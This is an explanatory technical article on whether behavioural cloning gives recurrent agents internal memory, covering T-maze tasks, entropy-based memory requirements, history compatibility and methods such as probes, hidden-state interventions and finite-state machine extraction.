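# Does copying a teacher's actions give an agent internal memory?

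## What does the question mean, and what counts as internal memory?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the student, learns a behaviour from recordings of a teacher, which may be a person, a hand-written program or another network. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, each recording pairs the situation the teacher faced at a given moment with the action it took, and training adjusts the student until it does the same. The method dates to the late 1980s and ALVINN, an early self-driving system that mapped camera images to driving commands. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, video games and healthcare among the method's later uses.

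Some behaviour depends on things that are no longer visible. Suppose a robot sees a marking that shows which slot an object belongs in, waits while the marking is hidden, and then places the object. A student can copy the placement only if some information about the marking survives the wait, and the recordings don't label what that information is. The question is whether learning to match the teacher's actions is enough to preserve this information, and how much a successful match reveals about what is inside the student.

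No published study seems to address exactly this question. The closest is *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, a September 2026 preprint by Li, Xu and colleagues. They train small networks to copy teachers in simulated robot tasks and mazes, and measure in bits how much information each network carries from one step to the next. Much of the other evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so it bears on imitation only indirectly.

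### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)$ for the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives to the teacher's action $a_t$, where $x_t$ is whatever the student has to go on at step $t$. Over $N$ recorded steps the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t).$$

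A step adds nothing to the sum if the student gives the teacher's action probability 1, adds 1 if the probability is one half, and adds about 6.6 if it is one hundredth. Minimising the loss means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the most basic version of the loss counts the steps on which student and teacher disagree, while practitioners widely use the logarithm.

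Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid the words "teacher" and "student" because they are also used in knowledge distillation, a related technique. In distillation, the student receives the teacher's probability for each action, say 80 per cent for turning right and 20 per cent for turning left, whereas in behavioural cloning it receives only the turn the teacher took.

In plain imitation, matching the teacher's actions is the only training objective that could make it useful for the student to store information about the past. The loss contains no term for what the student stores, except in the work of Li and colleagues, who add a penalty on stored information. Their basic set-up still counts as plain imitation because the penalty can only discourage storage.

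### What the student receives and what it carries forward

In textbook accounts of imitation, the student usually sees the full state of its world, meaning everything that affects what happens next. Memory becomes relevant when the student sees only part of that state. An observation is what the student receives at a single step, and it may be incomplete. For example, a camera image may not show a marking that was visible a minute ago. The history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far.

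A feedforward student computes each action from its current input alone. A recurrent student also passes a hidden state, a list of numbers, from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t).$$

A recurrent network and a feedforward student both take in one observation $o_t$ at a time. The recurrent network's hidden state $h_t$ can depend on the first observation, $o_1$, but nothing inside the feedforward student can unless its input includes old observations.

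The hidden state also explains how training on actions could produce memory at all. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and it finds that direction, the gradient, by working backwards through the computation. If the student acts wrongly at step $T$, the error depends on $h_T$, which depends on $h_{T-1}$, and so on back to the step on which the cue appeared. The chain rule multiplies these dependences together:

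$$\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}.$$

Backpropagation through time lets a mistake at the end change how the network responds to the cue at the beginning, even though no label marked the cue as important. This works only if the window over which the gradient runs covers the whole stretch from cue to action. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a recurrent agent trained on rewards with a 30-step window recalled a single bit well over delays of up to 30 steps and performed essentially at random beyond that. Two feedforward agents learned nothing once the task was longer than one step.

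### The T-maze and the memory chain

The T-maze, one of two tasks that recur throughout this literature, comes from experiments on animals. A cue for left or right appears once, at the start, and at the far end of a corridor the agent must turn the way the cue indicated. The delay, the number of steps between seeing the cue and acting on it, grows with the length of the corridor. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, designed a "passive" version in which the agent starts on the cue and so always sees it. In this version, an agent that acts only on its current observation can at best guess the goal, for an expected return of 0.5 out of 1.

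Variants of the T-Maze rule out particular shortcuts. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an Endless T-Maze, a series of corridors that each have a new cue. The cue reads zero after the first step in its corridor, so the agent has to hold the new cue and also overwrite the old one.

In the memory chain, several bits appear at the start and then vanish. According to the benchmark collection *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), the observation at the last step gives the index of one bit, and the agent must report that bit. The agent has to remember all the bits because it can't know in advance which one it will need. The T-maze mainly tests how long an agent can remember something, while the memory chain also tests how much it can remember.

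A student can have a low loss without any memory, as the T-maze shows. If the corridor takes 100 forward moves and ends in one turn, a student with no memory can predict every forward move perfectly and give left and right a probability of one half each. On average, it then matches 99.5 per cent of the teacher's actions, with a loss of about 0.01 per step, but it still reaches the wrong goal half the time.

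### Recorded runs and the student's own runs

There are two ways to test a student. Under teacher forcing, it receives the observations from a recorded teacher run at each step, regardless of what it would have done. In closed loop, its own actions determine what it sees next. Behavioural cloning trains under teacher forcing, so small errors in closed loop can lead the student into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. In the classical worst case that Foster and colleagues review, the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the episode's length. They prove that with the logarithmic loss, it need only grow linearly when the teacher is deterministic and the student applies the same rule at every step.

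Their main results assume that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. A feedforward student in a T-maze violates that assumption because the correct turn cannot be determined from the junction's appearance, and more recordings will not help.

A student can also fail in closed loop even though it has a memory. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot lifts an object, and the sag of the arm reveals which of four masses the object has. After a wait, the robot must grasp from the side that corresponds to that mass. Some students, trained with another objective in addition to imitation, remembered the mass correctly on recorded runs. When they controlled the robot themselves, they chose the correct side only 30 per cent of the time after a six-step wait, where chance is 25 per cent. When the scripted teacher did the lifting while the student watched, and the student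 took over from the wait onwards, the figure rose to 99 per cent. The students probably failed because they lifted the object badly. In one run that the researchers examined, a clumsy partial grasp produced no clear sag to remember.

### Three conditions for internal memory

Osband and colleagues remark that nearly everyone finds memory intuitive but that it is hard to define rigorously. They avoid the problem by measuring only behaviour. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a question about what is inside the student needs a stricter criterion. From here on, internal memory means information held inside the agent that meets three conditions: it concerns the past, the current observation does not contain it, and changing it would change what the agent does.

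The first condition separates memory from the knowledge in a network's weights. A trained T-maze student's weights amount to the rule "turn the way the cue pointed", and they are the same in every episode. The direction the cue pointed in a particular episode is a separate fact, which a recurrent student can keep only in its hidden state. Resetting that state halfway down the corridor erases the direction but leaves the rule intact. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, draw a similar line between "declarative" memory, which serves within a single episode, and "procedural" memory, which carries skills across episodes or environments. However, they don't use "short-term" in the everyday sense of something held for part of an episode. They define it relative to the number of steps an agent takes in at once, which is one for a recurrent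 network, so they count any recall by its hidden state as long-term.

The second condition is easy to violate by accident. In the first recordings of the weighing task, the robot set objects down between 1 and 11 millimetres forward and slightly twisted, depending on their mass. A separate network could infer the mass from the observations during the wait with 88.5 per cent accuracy, so an agent could often have used the object's position instead of remembering its mass. Li and colleagues discarded the recordings and added a fixture that returned every object to the same position, after which the network's accuracy fell to chance.

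An agent can make such marks for itself. A T-maze student that drifts towards the left wall after a left cue needs no hidden state, because its position records the cue and every observation shows its position. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) ruled this out in its T-maze by keeping the player from acting on the cue for a set number of steps and then moving the player to the centre of the maze.

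The third condition allows the change in action to come later. If the robot's stored "left" is swapped for "right" while it waits, nothing visible changes until the grasp. But if no later action would differ, the information is only a residue. Li and colleagues found a case outside the network, in the position of the robot's arm. One camera-guided student held its arm in positions 5.7 centimetres apart depending on the slot cue, but then chose the slot no better than chance. They call this memory "written but not read".

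Ni and colleagues define a formal measure related to these conditions. Their policy memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that suffices to determine an agent's action probabilities. By this measure, the wall-hugging student correctly counts as needing only the present. But the measure captures only how far back the needed information lies, so a one-bit cue and a ten-bit cue at the same distance get the same score.

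### Counting in bits

Entropy supplies the missing quantity. For a variable $X$ with possible values $x$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is mostly predictable. A two-headed coin has zero. Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

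In a T-maze where a fair coin chooses the cue, the first observation displays the cue, so $H(\text{cue} \mid \text{observation}) = 0$. In the corridor the observation shows only walls, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a signpost in the corridor repeated the cue correctly nine times in ten, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits. Li and colleagues also measure memory as a conditional entropy. Their students carry a discrete code $C_t$ instead of a list of continuous numbers, and only $H(C_t \mid O_t)$, the information in the code beyond what the current observation gives, counts as memory. The memory requirement, the least that a student must carry to reproduce its teacher exactly, is also measured in bits.

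If a student uses only the current observation, its average loss at a given step cannot be lower than $H(A_t \mid O_t)$, the uncertainty about the teacher's action given that observation. If it can also use the whole history $H_t$, the minimum is $H(A_t \mid O_t, H_t)$. The difference between these two minimums is the entire incentive that plain imitation gives the student to use memory at that step. In a T-maze, the difference is 1 bit at the junction and zero everywhere else.

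### Three senses of "never trained to use it"

The claim that a student which copies actions was "never trained to use a memory" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

In the mildest sense, the teacher's behaviour needs memory, but training scores only the match in actions. Most of the evidence concerns this kind of case, which includes the T-maze and the memory chain. "Never trained" slightly exaggerates here, because the gradient does favour a useful memory through the actions that depend on it, although nobody specifies what to store or when.

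A student might also store information about the past that the copied behaviour never requires. In one task from Li and colleagues, an early probe identifies which of up to 512 masses an object has. The mass affects how the arm moves but never what the teacher chooses, so copying the teacher during the grasp requires zero bits of memory. Their plain students stored 0.10 bit or less at that stage. However, a penalty on stored information pushed towards this result, and a network without one might store much more.

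The phrase can also refer to memory that works outside the conditions of training, as when a student trained on corridors of ten steps faces one of fifty, or has to apply a remembered cue in a new task. A student that succeeds at ten steps may still fail at fifty, because its hidden state may lose the cue in between. Li and colleagues report each delay as a separate training condition, so a student that succeeds at twenty steps has practised at twenty. Their figures are evidence on whether imitation produces a memory, but provide little evidence on whether that memory works over longer delays than those in training.

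## When does copying a teacher's actions require memory?

In a T-maze, a student without memory can have zero loss on the forward moves, but it loses at least 1 bit at the junction, or ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). In Cherepanov and colleagues' version of the maze, an episode lasts one step longer than the corridor. The minimum average loss per step is therefore 0.693/11 = 0.063 nats for a ten-cell corridor and 0.693/101 = 0.007 nats for a hundred-cell corridor.

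A student that chose at random among four actions would have a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats per step. By the time the average loss has fallen to 0.007, training has removed 99.5 per cent of that loss without producing any memory. A student with perfect memory of the cue can even have a higher average loss than this. If it gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, its average loss is 0.010 nats, although it always reaches the right goal when it takes its most probable action. The loss therefore has to be measured separately on the steps where the past matters.

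Long episodes and late rewards don't reliably show which steps require memory. Ni and colleagues estimate how far back an optimal agent has to look in thirty tasks. In Delayed Catch, a game that withholds its rewards until the end, the best action depends only on the current observation. An agent that learns from rewards must connect the final reward with moves it made long before, but a student needs no memory to copy a player that acts on the current observation.

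The teacher's behavior can also make memory necessary, regardless of what the task rewards. If both arms of a T-maze gave the same reward, an agent learning from rewards could ignore the cue, but a student copying a teacher that follows the cue would still have to remember it.

### Grouping situations by what the teacher does

Li and colleagues work out how much an exact imitator has to remember. They begin with a single moment and put two situations in the same group if both give the student the same observation and the teacher would choose its action with the same probabilities in both. An exact student has to tell the groups apart whenever the observation doesn't do it, and it can ignore every difference within a group. Writing $G_t$ for the group at step $t$, the least information it needs for its current action is

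$$H(G_t \mid O_t).$$

In one task, a display shows the robot a number with up to 512 possible values, and the teacher grasps an object in one of four ways, depending on which quarter of the range the number falls in. Remembering the number would take up to 9 bits, but the robot needs only 2 to choose the grasp.

The groups depend on the teacher's probabilities, which matters when the teacher acts partly at random. Li and colleagues consider three equally likely hidden states in which the teacher goes left with probability $p$, $p$ and $1-p$. The first two states form one group, so the student needs to distinguish a group of probability 2/3 from one of probability 1/3:

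$$-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

Telling all three states apart would take $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. If $p$ is 0.7, knowing the group lowers the student's expected loss at that step by only about 0.1 bit, because the teacher's choice remains mostly unpredictable either way. So an exact imitator may have to store nearly a bit of information that reduces its training loss only slightly.

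The theory assumes that the history $H_t$ determines the teacher's behaviour, so that $H(G_t \mid O_t, H_t) = 0$. This rules out teachers with private information, because the student cannot remember what it never saw. The teacher may still act at random, as long as the history determines the probabilities of its actions.

### Information that only later actions need

$H(G_t \mid O_t)$ is the right quantity for a student that can look up its whole history whenever it acts, but a recurrent student can't do that. While the robot waits after the number has vanished, the teacher acts the same way whatever the number was. All the situations therefore fall into one group, and the current action needs 0 bits. A recurrent student that kept only what the current action needs would no longer have the number when it had to grasp.

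Li and colleagues therefore define the requirement over whole episodes. The student updates its discrete code by a fixed rule,

$$C_t = F_t(C_{t-1}, O_t, A_{t-1}),$$

and it chooses its action from $O_t$ and $C_t$. Nothing else inside the student passes between steps. The memory requirement at step $t$ is the smallest value of $H(C_t \mid O_t)$ among all students of this form that match the teacher's action probabilities at every step of the episode.

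To find that value, they ask which histories a student could safely treat as the same. They call such histories compatible and define compatibility backwards from the end of the episode:

- At the last step $T$, two histories $x$ and $x'$ are compatible if they end in the same observation and the teacher's action probabilities are the same after both.
- At an earlier step $t$, they are compatible if they meet those two conditions and also stay compatible after every continuation that could follow both of them. A continuation is the teacher's action at $t$ together with the next observation.

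In a T-maze with a cue, two corridor cells and a junction, there are two histories, one for each cue. Both end in the same observation at the junction, but the teacher turns left after one and right after the other, so they are incompatible. In the second corridor cell, the teacher moves forward in both cases, but the histories are already incompatible because moving forward and seeing the junction can follow either one and leads to an incompatible pair. By the same reasoning, they are incompatible in the first corridor cell. The reasoning stops at the cue, where the two observations differ and the student can see which history it is in.

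If compatibility sorts the histories at each step into separate classes, the classes are what an exact student has to remember. Sorting of this kind requires the relation to be transitive: if a first history is compatible with a second, and the second with a third, then the first must also be compatible with the third. Under this condition, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\text{memory requirement at step } t \;=\; H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t) \;\ge\; H(G_t \mid O_t),$$

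where $\Gamma_t$ is the class that contains the current history.

The proof has two halves, one showing that no exact student can carry less and the other that some student needs no more.

To prove the lower bound, suppose two histories leave an exact student with the same observation and the same code. The student then chooses its action with the same probabilities after both, and so does the teacher, because the student is exact. If the same action and next observation follow both histories, the update rule receives identical inputs, so the student again has the same code after each. This argument repeats until the end of the episode, so two histories that share an observation and a code are always compatible. An exact student must therefore give incompatible histories different codes, which means its observation and code together determine $\Gamma_t$. The code must contain at least as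 much information as the class does.

For the other half, suppose the student uses the class as its code. It can choose the right action because the teacher behaves identically throughout a class. It can also update the code, because compatible histories stay compatible after any continuation they share, so the old class, the action and the new observation determine the new class. The same student attains the minimum at every step, so reducing what it carries at one step never requires it to carry more later.

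In the T-maze, the agent needs 0 bits of memory at the cue and 1 bit from the first corridor cell until the turn. The requirement is the same whether the corridor has ten cells or a thousand, though a longer corridor may make the memory harder to learn.

### The two-decision task

Li and colleagues built a task that most clearly shows the difference between what a student needs to know for its current action and what it must remember for later ones. A robot arm sees two independent cues, each with two equally likely values. One indicates the side from which to grasp an object, and the other indicates the slot in which to put it. Then the cues vanish, and the robot waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

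| Stage | What the teacher's action depends on | Needed for the current action | Memory requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wait | neither cue | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Decision to grasp | side | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Second wait | neither cue | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Decision to place | slot | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Afterwards | neither cue | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The backward definition explains the last column. With two sides, left and right, and two slots, A and B, there are four histories. During the first wait, left-A and right-A look alike and lead to the same action, but they will conflict at the grasp. Left-A and left-B won't conflict until the placement. Every pair conflicts at some point, so the four histories form four equally likely classes, which take 2 bits to distinguish. After the grasp, left-A and right-A have no more conflicts ahead, so they merge, as do left-B and right-B. That leaves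 two classes, which take 1 bit.

The student needs four memory states during the first wait, although it never chooses between more than two options. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two columns of bits anticipatory memory. It is 2 bits in the first wait and 1 bit in the second, and a method based only on the relation between observations and current actions would detect none of it.

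When the cues for two decisions overlap, the memory requirement changes differently over time. In one version of the task with the displayed number, the teacher's grasp depends on which quarter of the range the number falls in, and its placement depends on which half. The quarter determines the half, so the student needs only 2 bits for both decisions and 1 bit after the grasp. In another version, the placement depends on which eighth of the range the number falls in. The eighth also determines the quarter, so the student needs 3 bits and must keep all of them until it places the object. In both versions, the requirement is the same whether the display has 32 possible numbers or 512.

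In a memory chain with $b$ bits of context, the student must remember all $b$ bits from when they disappear until the query appears. From then until it acts, it needs to remember only one bit, the value of the queried bit.

### Cues that appear again

Compatibility depends only on continuations that can follow both histories, so a student doesn't have to store a cue if it will see that cue again before needing it.

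Suppose the two-decision task showed the slot cue again just before the placement. Take two histories that differ only in the slot and end one step before the second display. The next observation shows "A" after one history and "B" after the other. No continuation can follow both, so the histories cannot conflict and count as compatible. The same holds at every earlier step back to the first display, because any continuation the histories share leads to a compatible pair. The slot therefore adds nothing to the memory requirement. Li and colleagues confirm this on a small symbolic version of the task, where the requirement is 1 bit before the first decision and 0 after it.

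The weighing task is a physical example, in which the side the robot grasps depends on the object's mass. The student needs 2 bits of memory before the grasp and none afterward, because lifting the object again reveals its mass. It can therefore forget the mass once it has grasped the object and still imitate the teacher exactly.

A stricter relation treats two histories as equivalent only if exactly the same continuations can follow them. This relation is always transitive, and Li and colleagues use it to get an upper bound on the memory requirement, while $H(G_t \mid O_t)$ gives a lower bound. But the upper bound can include information that a student doesn't need. In the task with up to 512 hidden masses, heavier objects will later make the arm sag further, so the possible observations differ between heavy and light objects. The stricter relation counts 1 bit for this difference during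 the grasp, when the true requirement is zero.

### When compatibility is not transitive

Ignoring continuations that only one history can have creates a complication. For example, suppose a delivery robot has read one of three equally likely labels, A, B or C, and is now driving down a hallway with the label out of view. After A it will come to either the main door or the east door, and after C to either the main door or the west door. After B it always comes to the loading bay. At the main door, the teacher turns left if the label was A and right if it was C.

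A and B are compatible because no observation can follow both. B and C are compatible for the same reason. But A and C are incompatible because both can lead to the main door, where the teacher acts differently after A than after C. Compatibility is therefore no longer transitive, so it doesn't divide the histories into natural classes. Merging all histories linked by a chain of compatible pairs would combine all three labels, and the student would have to guess what to do at the main door.

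An exact student must store A and C in different memory states, but B can share a state with either. Either way, one state has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, so the minimum is again 0.918 bits. The general lower bound, based on the current action, is 0 bits because the robot drives forward whatever the label. The upper bound, based on the stricter relation, is 1.585 bits because that relation separates all three labels. Li and colleagues use a three-history example with this structure to show that the requirement can lie strictly between the two bounds.

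Exact students also no longer all have to remember the same thing. One might store the distinction between "A or B" and "C", while another might store the distinction between "A" and "B or C". In the transitive case, every exact student's observation and code together determine the same classes, even if some students store more.

In general, finding the minimum memory requires searching over ways of dividing the histories into memory states. Every pair of histories in a state must be compatible, and if the same continuation can follow two histories in one state, it must lead both to the same state at the next step. Li and colleagues prove that the divisions with these two properties correspond exactly to the students that imitate perfectly, so the lowest entropy among these divisions is the minimum memory required.

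Searching all the divisions works only for small problems. In one non-transitive task, signposts in a grid corridor reveal a goal, and the agent then crosses a hall, turns, crosses a second hall and turns again. A hidden drift pushes the agent sideways at each step in the halls. With three possible drifts there are up to 384 histories per step, and the exact search hadn't finished after 25 minutes.

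They avoided this problem by bounding the answer from above and below. For the upper bound, they built one valid division and measured its entropy. For the lower bound, they drew a graph with a line between every two incompatible histories that share an observation, then looked for the lowest-entropy colouring in which no line joins two histories of the same colour. The colours represent memory states, but the colouring may ignore the rule about successors, so no exact student's memory can have lower entropy. In the delivery example, the graph has a single line, between A and C, and the colouring bound is 0.918 bits. In the corridor, the two bounds met at 2 bits in the first hall and 1 bit in the second, for up to 13 possible drifts. These figures are the same as for a corridor with no drift, because an exact student can forget the drift when the agent's position keeps showing it.

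These results answer the question for particular finite tasks, but Li and colleagues offer no efficient method for the general case. This limitation is less serious for the experiments because compatibility is always transitive if histories with the same observation and the same teacher behaviour also have the same possible continuations. The two-decision task and tasks where a cue precedes a corridor meet this condition. Transitivity is also straightforward to check directly on a finite model.

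### The older theory of minimal machines

The idea of merging pasts whose differences don't affect the future is much older than imitation learning. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about finite-state machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same string is added to the end of both, the machine accepts both results or rejects both. The smallest machine that accepts and rejects the same strings has one state for each class of equivalent strings.

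A machine that accepts binary numbers divisible by three, for example, needs only three states, however long the number, because it only has to remember the remainder of the digits read so far. If that remainder is $r$ and the next digit is $d$, the new remainder is that of $2r + d$ divided by three, so the machine doesn't need the earlier digits. The transitive case of the theorem about imitation is close to this, with the student's history in place of the string and the teacher's action probabilities in place of acceptance.

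The Myhill–Nerode theorem assumes that any string can follow any other. Circuit designers often know that some input sequences will never occur, and don't care what the circuit would do with them. In 1959, Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger studied how to minimise such incompletely specified machines. Li and colleagues describe their non-transitive case as related to this problem.

Larrauri and Bloem (2021) set out the modern version of the theory in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines*. A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and its current input. They call two states compatible if both states give the same outputs for every input sequence defined at both, and note that compatibility is reflexive and symmetric but not necessarily transitive. So the difficulty in the delivery example was already known in circuit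 design.

They also study a machine, the tail, whose inputs all come from another machine, the head. Since the head can't produce every possible sequence, a smaller machine may be able to replace the tail without changing the pair's behaviour. Similarly, a student copying a teacher gets its inputs from its surroundings, and it has to match the teacher only on sequences that can occur. The analogy is imperfect because the student's actions also affect what it sees next, whereas the tail sends nothing back to the head.

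Larrauri and Bloem note that, for incompletely specified machines, deciding whether some machine with at most $n$ states meets the specification is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on every case. Fully specified machines don't have this problem. The hardness result concerns the number of states, whereas Li and colleagues minimise entropy, and they don't claim that the result carries over.

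A student can need several memory states even when it has to store very little information on average. If the cue in a T-maze points left 99 times in 100, an exact student still needs two memory states in the corridor, but it has to store only 0.08 bits on average. A student that always turned left would be right 99 per cent of the time, and the average incentive to remember the cue at the junction would also be 0.08 bits.

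### Exact imitation and training

These figures apply to students that match the teacher exactly. A student that is allowed some mistakes can often use less memory. Li and colleagues consider a single decision with four equally likely groups, each calling for a different action. Always choosing correctly takes 2 bits. A student that merges two of the groups and always picks the action for one of them carries 1.5 bits and is wrong a quarter of the time. If it merges three, it carries 0.81 bits and is wrong half the time. With no memory, it is wrong three quarters of the time. For approximate imitation over a whole episode, they have only a lower bound, so their results don't give an exact memory requirement for a trained student that falls slightly short of its teacher.

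The memory requirement also depends on how much detail one includes when describing the task. For the robots, Li and colleagues compute it from a symbolic model that records the stage of the task, the cues and the choices that can be read off the arm's position. The teacher's real movements contain more detail. In the two-decision task, the distance the arm travels per step during the second wait varies by up to 40 per cent with the object's starting position, which is out of sight by then. The 2 bits required in the first wait are for choosing the correct side and slot. Nobody has calculated how much memory is required to reproduce the arm's path to the millimetre.

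Li and colleagues calculate the memory requirement over the histories that occur when the teacher is in control, so it also does not cover situations that the student gets into through its own errors.

The proof shows that a student with the minimal memory exists, but it does not involve training. Li and colleagues write that the theorem "specifies the target, not a learning guarantee". In the version of the number task that requires 3 bits, eight memory states are enough in principle, but none of 24 training runs with eight available states found a code that passed their test, even with an extra objective meant to help.

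## How can one tell whether a student has formed memory?

Li and colleagues can test their students' memory directly because they build the students to carry a discrete code. An ordinary recurrent student carries unlabelled continuous numbers, so researchers have to infer what information the numbers encode. They can do this in several ways, but the easier ones rule out fewer alternative explanations.

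### Success on a task that needs memory

A T-maze student with no information about the cue reaches the correct goal half the time. If a student reaches it almost every time, it must still have information about the cue at the junction. But that information may come from its position, or from some detail of the observation that the designers overlooked, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the student has formed internal memory.

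Failure doesn't show that memory is absent either. Some students in the weighing task remembered the mass on recorded runs but usually chose the wrong side when they did the lifting themselves.

An average over several students may also not show how many of them have memory. Li and colleagues trained 16 students on one version of the two-decision task, and they chose the correct slot 68 per cent of the time on average. Five of them had error rates below 5 per cent on recorded runs. If those five were always right and the other eleven guessed, the average would be 66 per cent, so an average of 68 per cent need not mean that all 16 had a weak memory.

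### Decoding the cue from the hidden state

A probe is a separate model, often a simple linear classifier, that predicts the cue from the student's hidden state. The researcher runs the student through many episodes and records the cue and the hidden state at a chosen step. The researcher then fits the probe to some of the episodes and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the cue better than chance in the test episodes, the hidden state contains information about the cue.

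Information in a student's hidden state counts as memory only if the current observation lacks it. In the two-decision task, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the robot's observations alone. During the first wait, the classifiers identified the grasp side 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. During the grasp, they identified it 99 per cent of the time, because the arm had moved to that side. So if a probe found the side in a student's hidden state during the first wait, that would be evidence of memory. The same result during the grasp might only mean that the student had processed its current observation.

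The result also depends on the kind of probe. Suppose the correct turn in a maze depends on whether two earlier cues match, and a student's hidden state stores each cue as a separate number. A flexible probe could compute whether the cues match even if the student never does, while a linear probe could not.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the student uses the information. Li and colleagues built students with two separate internal codes for the task with up to 512 hidden masses. One code went only to a part of the network that had to identify the mass. The policy, the part that chooses actions, read only the other code. The first code held between 2.5 and 5.2 bits of information about the mass, and the policy's code held at most 0.03. A probe on the student's whole internal state would have found the information in the first code, although the policy had no access to it.

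A network can also store a cue and respond to it wrongly. In *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning*, a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Liège, De Geeter trained T-maze agents with only three numbers in their hidden state. They learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. One agent's hidden state settled into two clearly different patterns for the two cues, which a probe could easily have told apart. But after one of the cues, the agent kept trying to go up while still in the corridor and never reached the junction. De Geeter attributes this to training corridors that were too short for the hidden state to finish settling, so the agent never learned what to do once it had.

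### Changing the hidden state

Changing an agent's stored information and observing what it does is a more direct test of whether the agent uses that information. De Geeter did this with another of the three-number agents. One number stayed near −1 when the treasure was at the bottom of the junction and near 1 when it was at the top. Halfway down a corridor of length 100, De Geeter set this number to the opposite value. With either cue, a second number then moved to the value it normally had after the other cue, and the agent turned the wrong way at the junction.

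The third number in the agent's hidden state dropped sharply at the junction, so it seemed to signal the end of the corridor. Lowering it in mid-corridor should then have made the agent turn early, but it didn't. The agent started trying to turn only when De Geeter lowered the second number as well. Watching the hidden state had revealed only one of the two numbers the signal depended on. In a different agent, changing a single number was enough.

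This is good evidence that the agent's turn depended on the stored cue, but it comes from one agent trained on rewards. The agent also used recurrent units that can settle at either of two stable values, which makes the cue unusually easy to find. A student with a larger hidden state might spread the cue over many numbers or store it twice, and then changing one copy might have no effect.

Setting one of the student's internal numbers to zero can wrongly suggest that the number stored the cue. If the number is never near zero in normal use, the student may act strangely for reasons unrelated to the cue. Replacing the number with its value from an episode with the other cue makes this error less likely.

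In a recurrent network without random choices, the hidden state and the later observations determine every later action. So if a researcher copies the entire hidden state from a left-cue episode into a right-cue episode, and the observations from then on are the same in both, the student has to turn as it did after the left cue. This confirms that the cue is somewhere in the hidden state rather than in the agent's position, but the researcher has to swap smaller parts of the state to find out where.

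### Extracting a finite-state machine

If a network has many numbers in its hidden state, it may be easier to replace the whole state with a small set of discrete ones. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a trained recurrent network into a finite-state machine in five steps:

1. Run the network and record, at each step, its hidden state and the features that it computes from the observation.
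2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder compresses its input with an encoder $E$ and reconstructs it with a decoder $D$. Here, each number in the compressed version must be −1, 0 or 1, so the output is $D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that the features and the hidden state pass through them at every step. If the network now performs worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
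4. Run the modified network and tabulate its transitions. Each distinct compressed hidden state becomes a state of the machine, and each distinct compressed feature vector becomes an input symbol. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol that occurred.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that it doesn't need to distinguish, and symbols that always have the same effect.

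Rounding to three values has no useful gradient, so training in step 2 passes the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there. Before rounding, Koul and colleagues also apply the activation function $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, whose slope is zero at $x = 0$, which makes it easier for the encoder to produce the middle value.

A machine has memory only if its next state depends on its previous state as well as on the current symbol. Having several states is not enough. Each state in this type of machine has one fixed action, so a policy that uses three actions needs at least three states even if it has no memory.

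Koul and colleagues checked the method on networks trained by imitation, using tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. These included their Mode Counter tasks and some tasks of accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. One network had to accept strings with an even number of each digit, which takes four states. With 16 numbers in the compressed hidden state, the method found 316 states and reduced them to the correct four. With eight numbers, the modified network was right only 96 per cent of the time and minimisation left 115 states, so a small reconstruction error can make a simple memory look complicated.

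They then applied the method to agents trained with rewards to play Atari games. For Pong, one machine shrank from 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols and still got the maximum score. Each symbol led to the same state whatever the previous state, so they concluded that the policy needed no memory. For Bowling, the machine had only one symbol, so it played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

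Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, revised this interpretation. They found that minimisation merges states from quite different situations in the game, which hides how the policy works. They instead started from the full machine and replaced each fixed run of states with a single arrow, leaving only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

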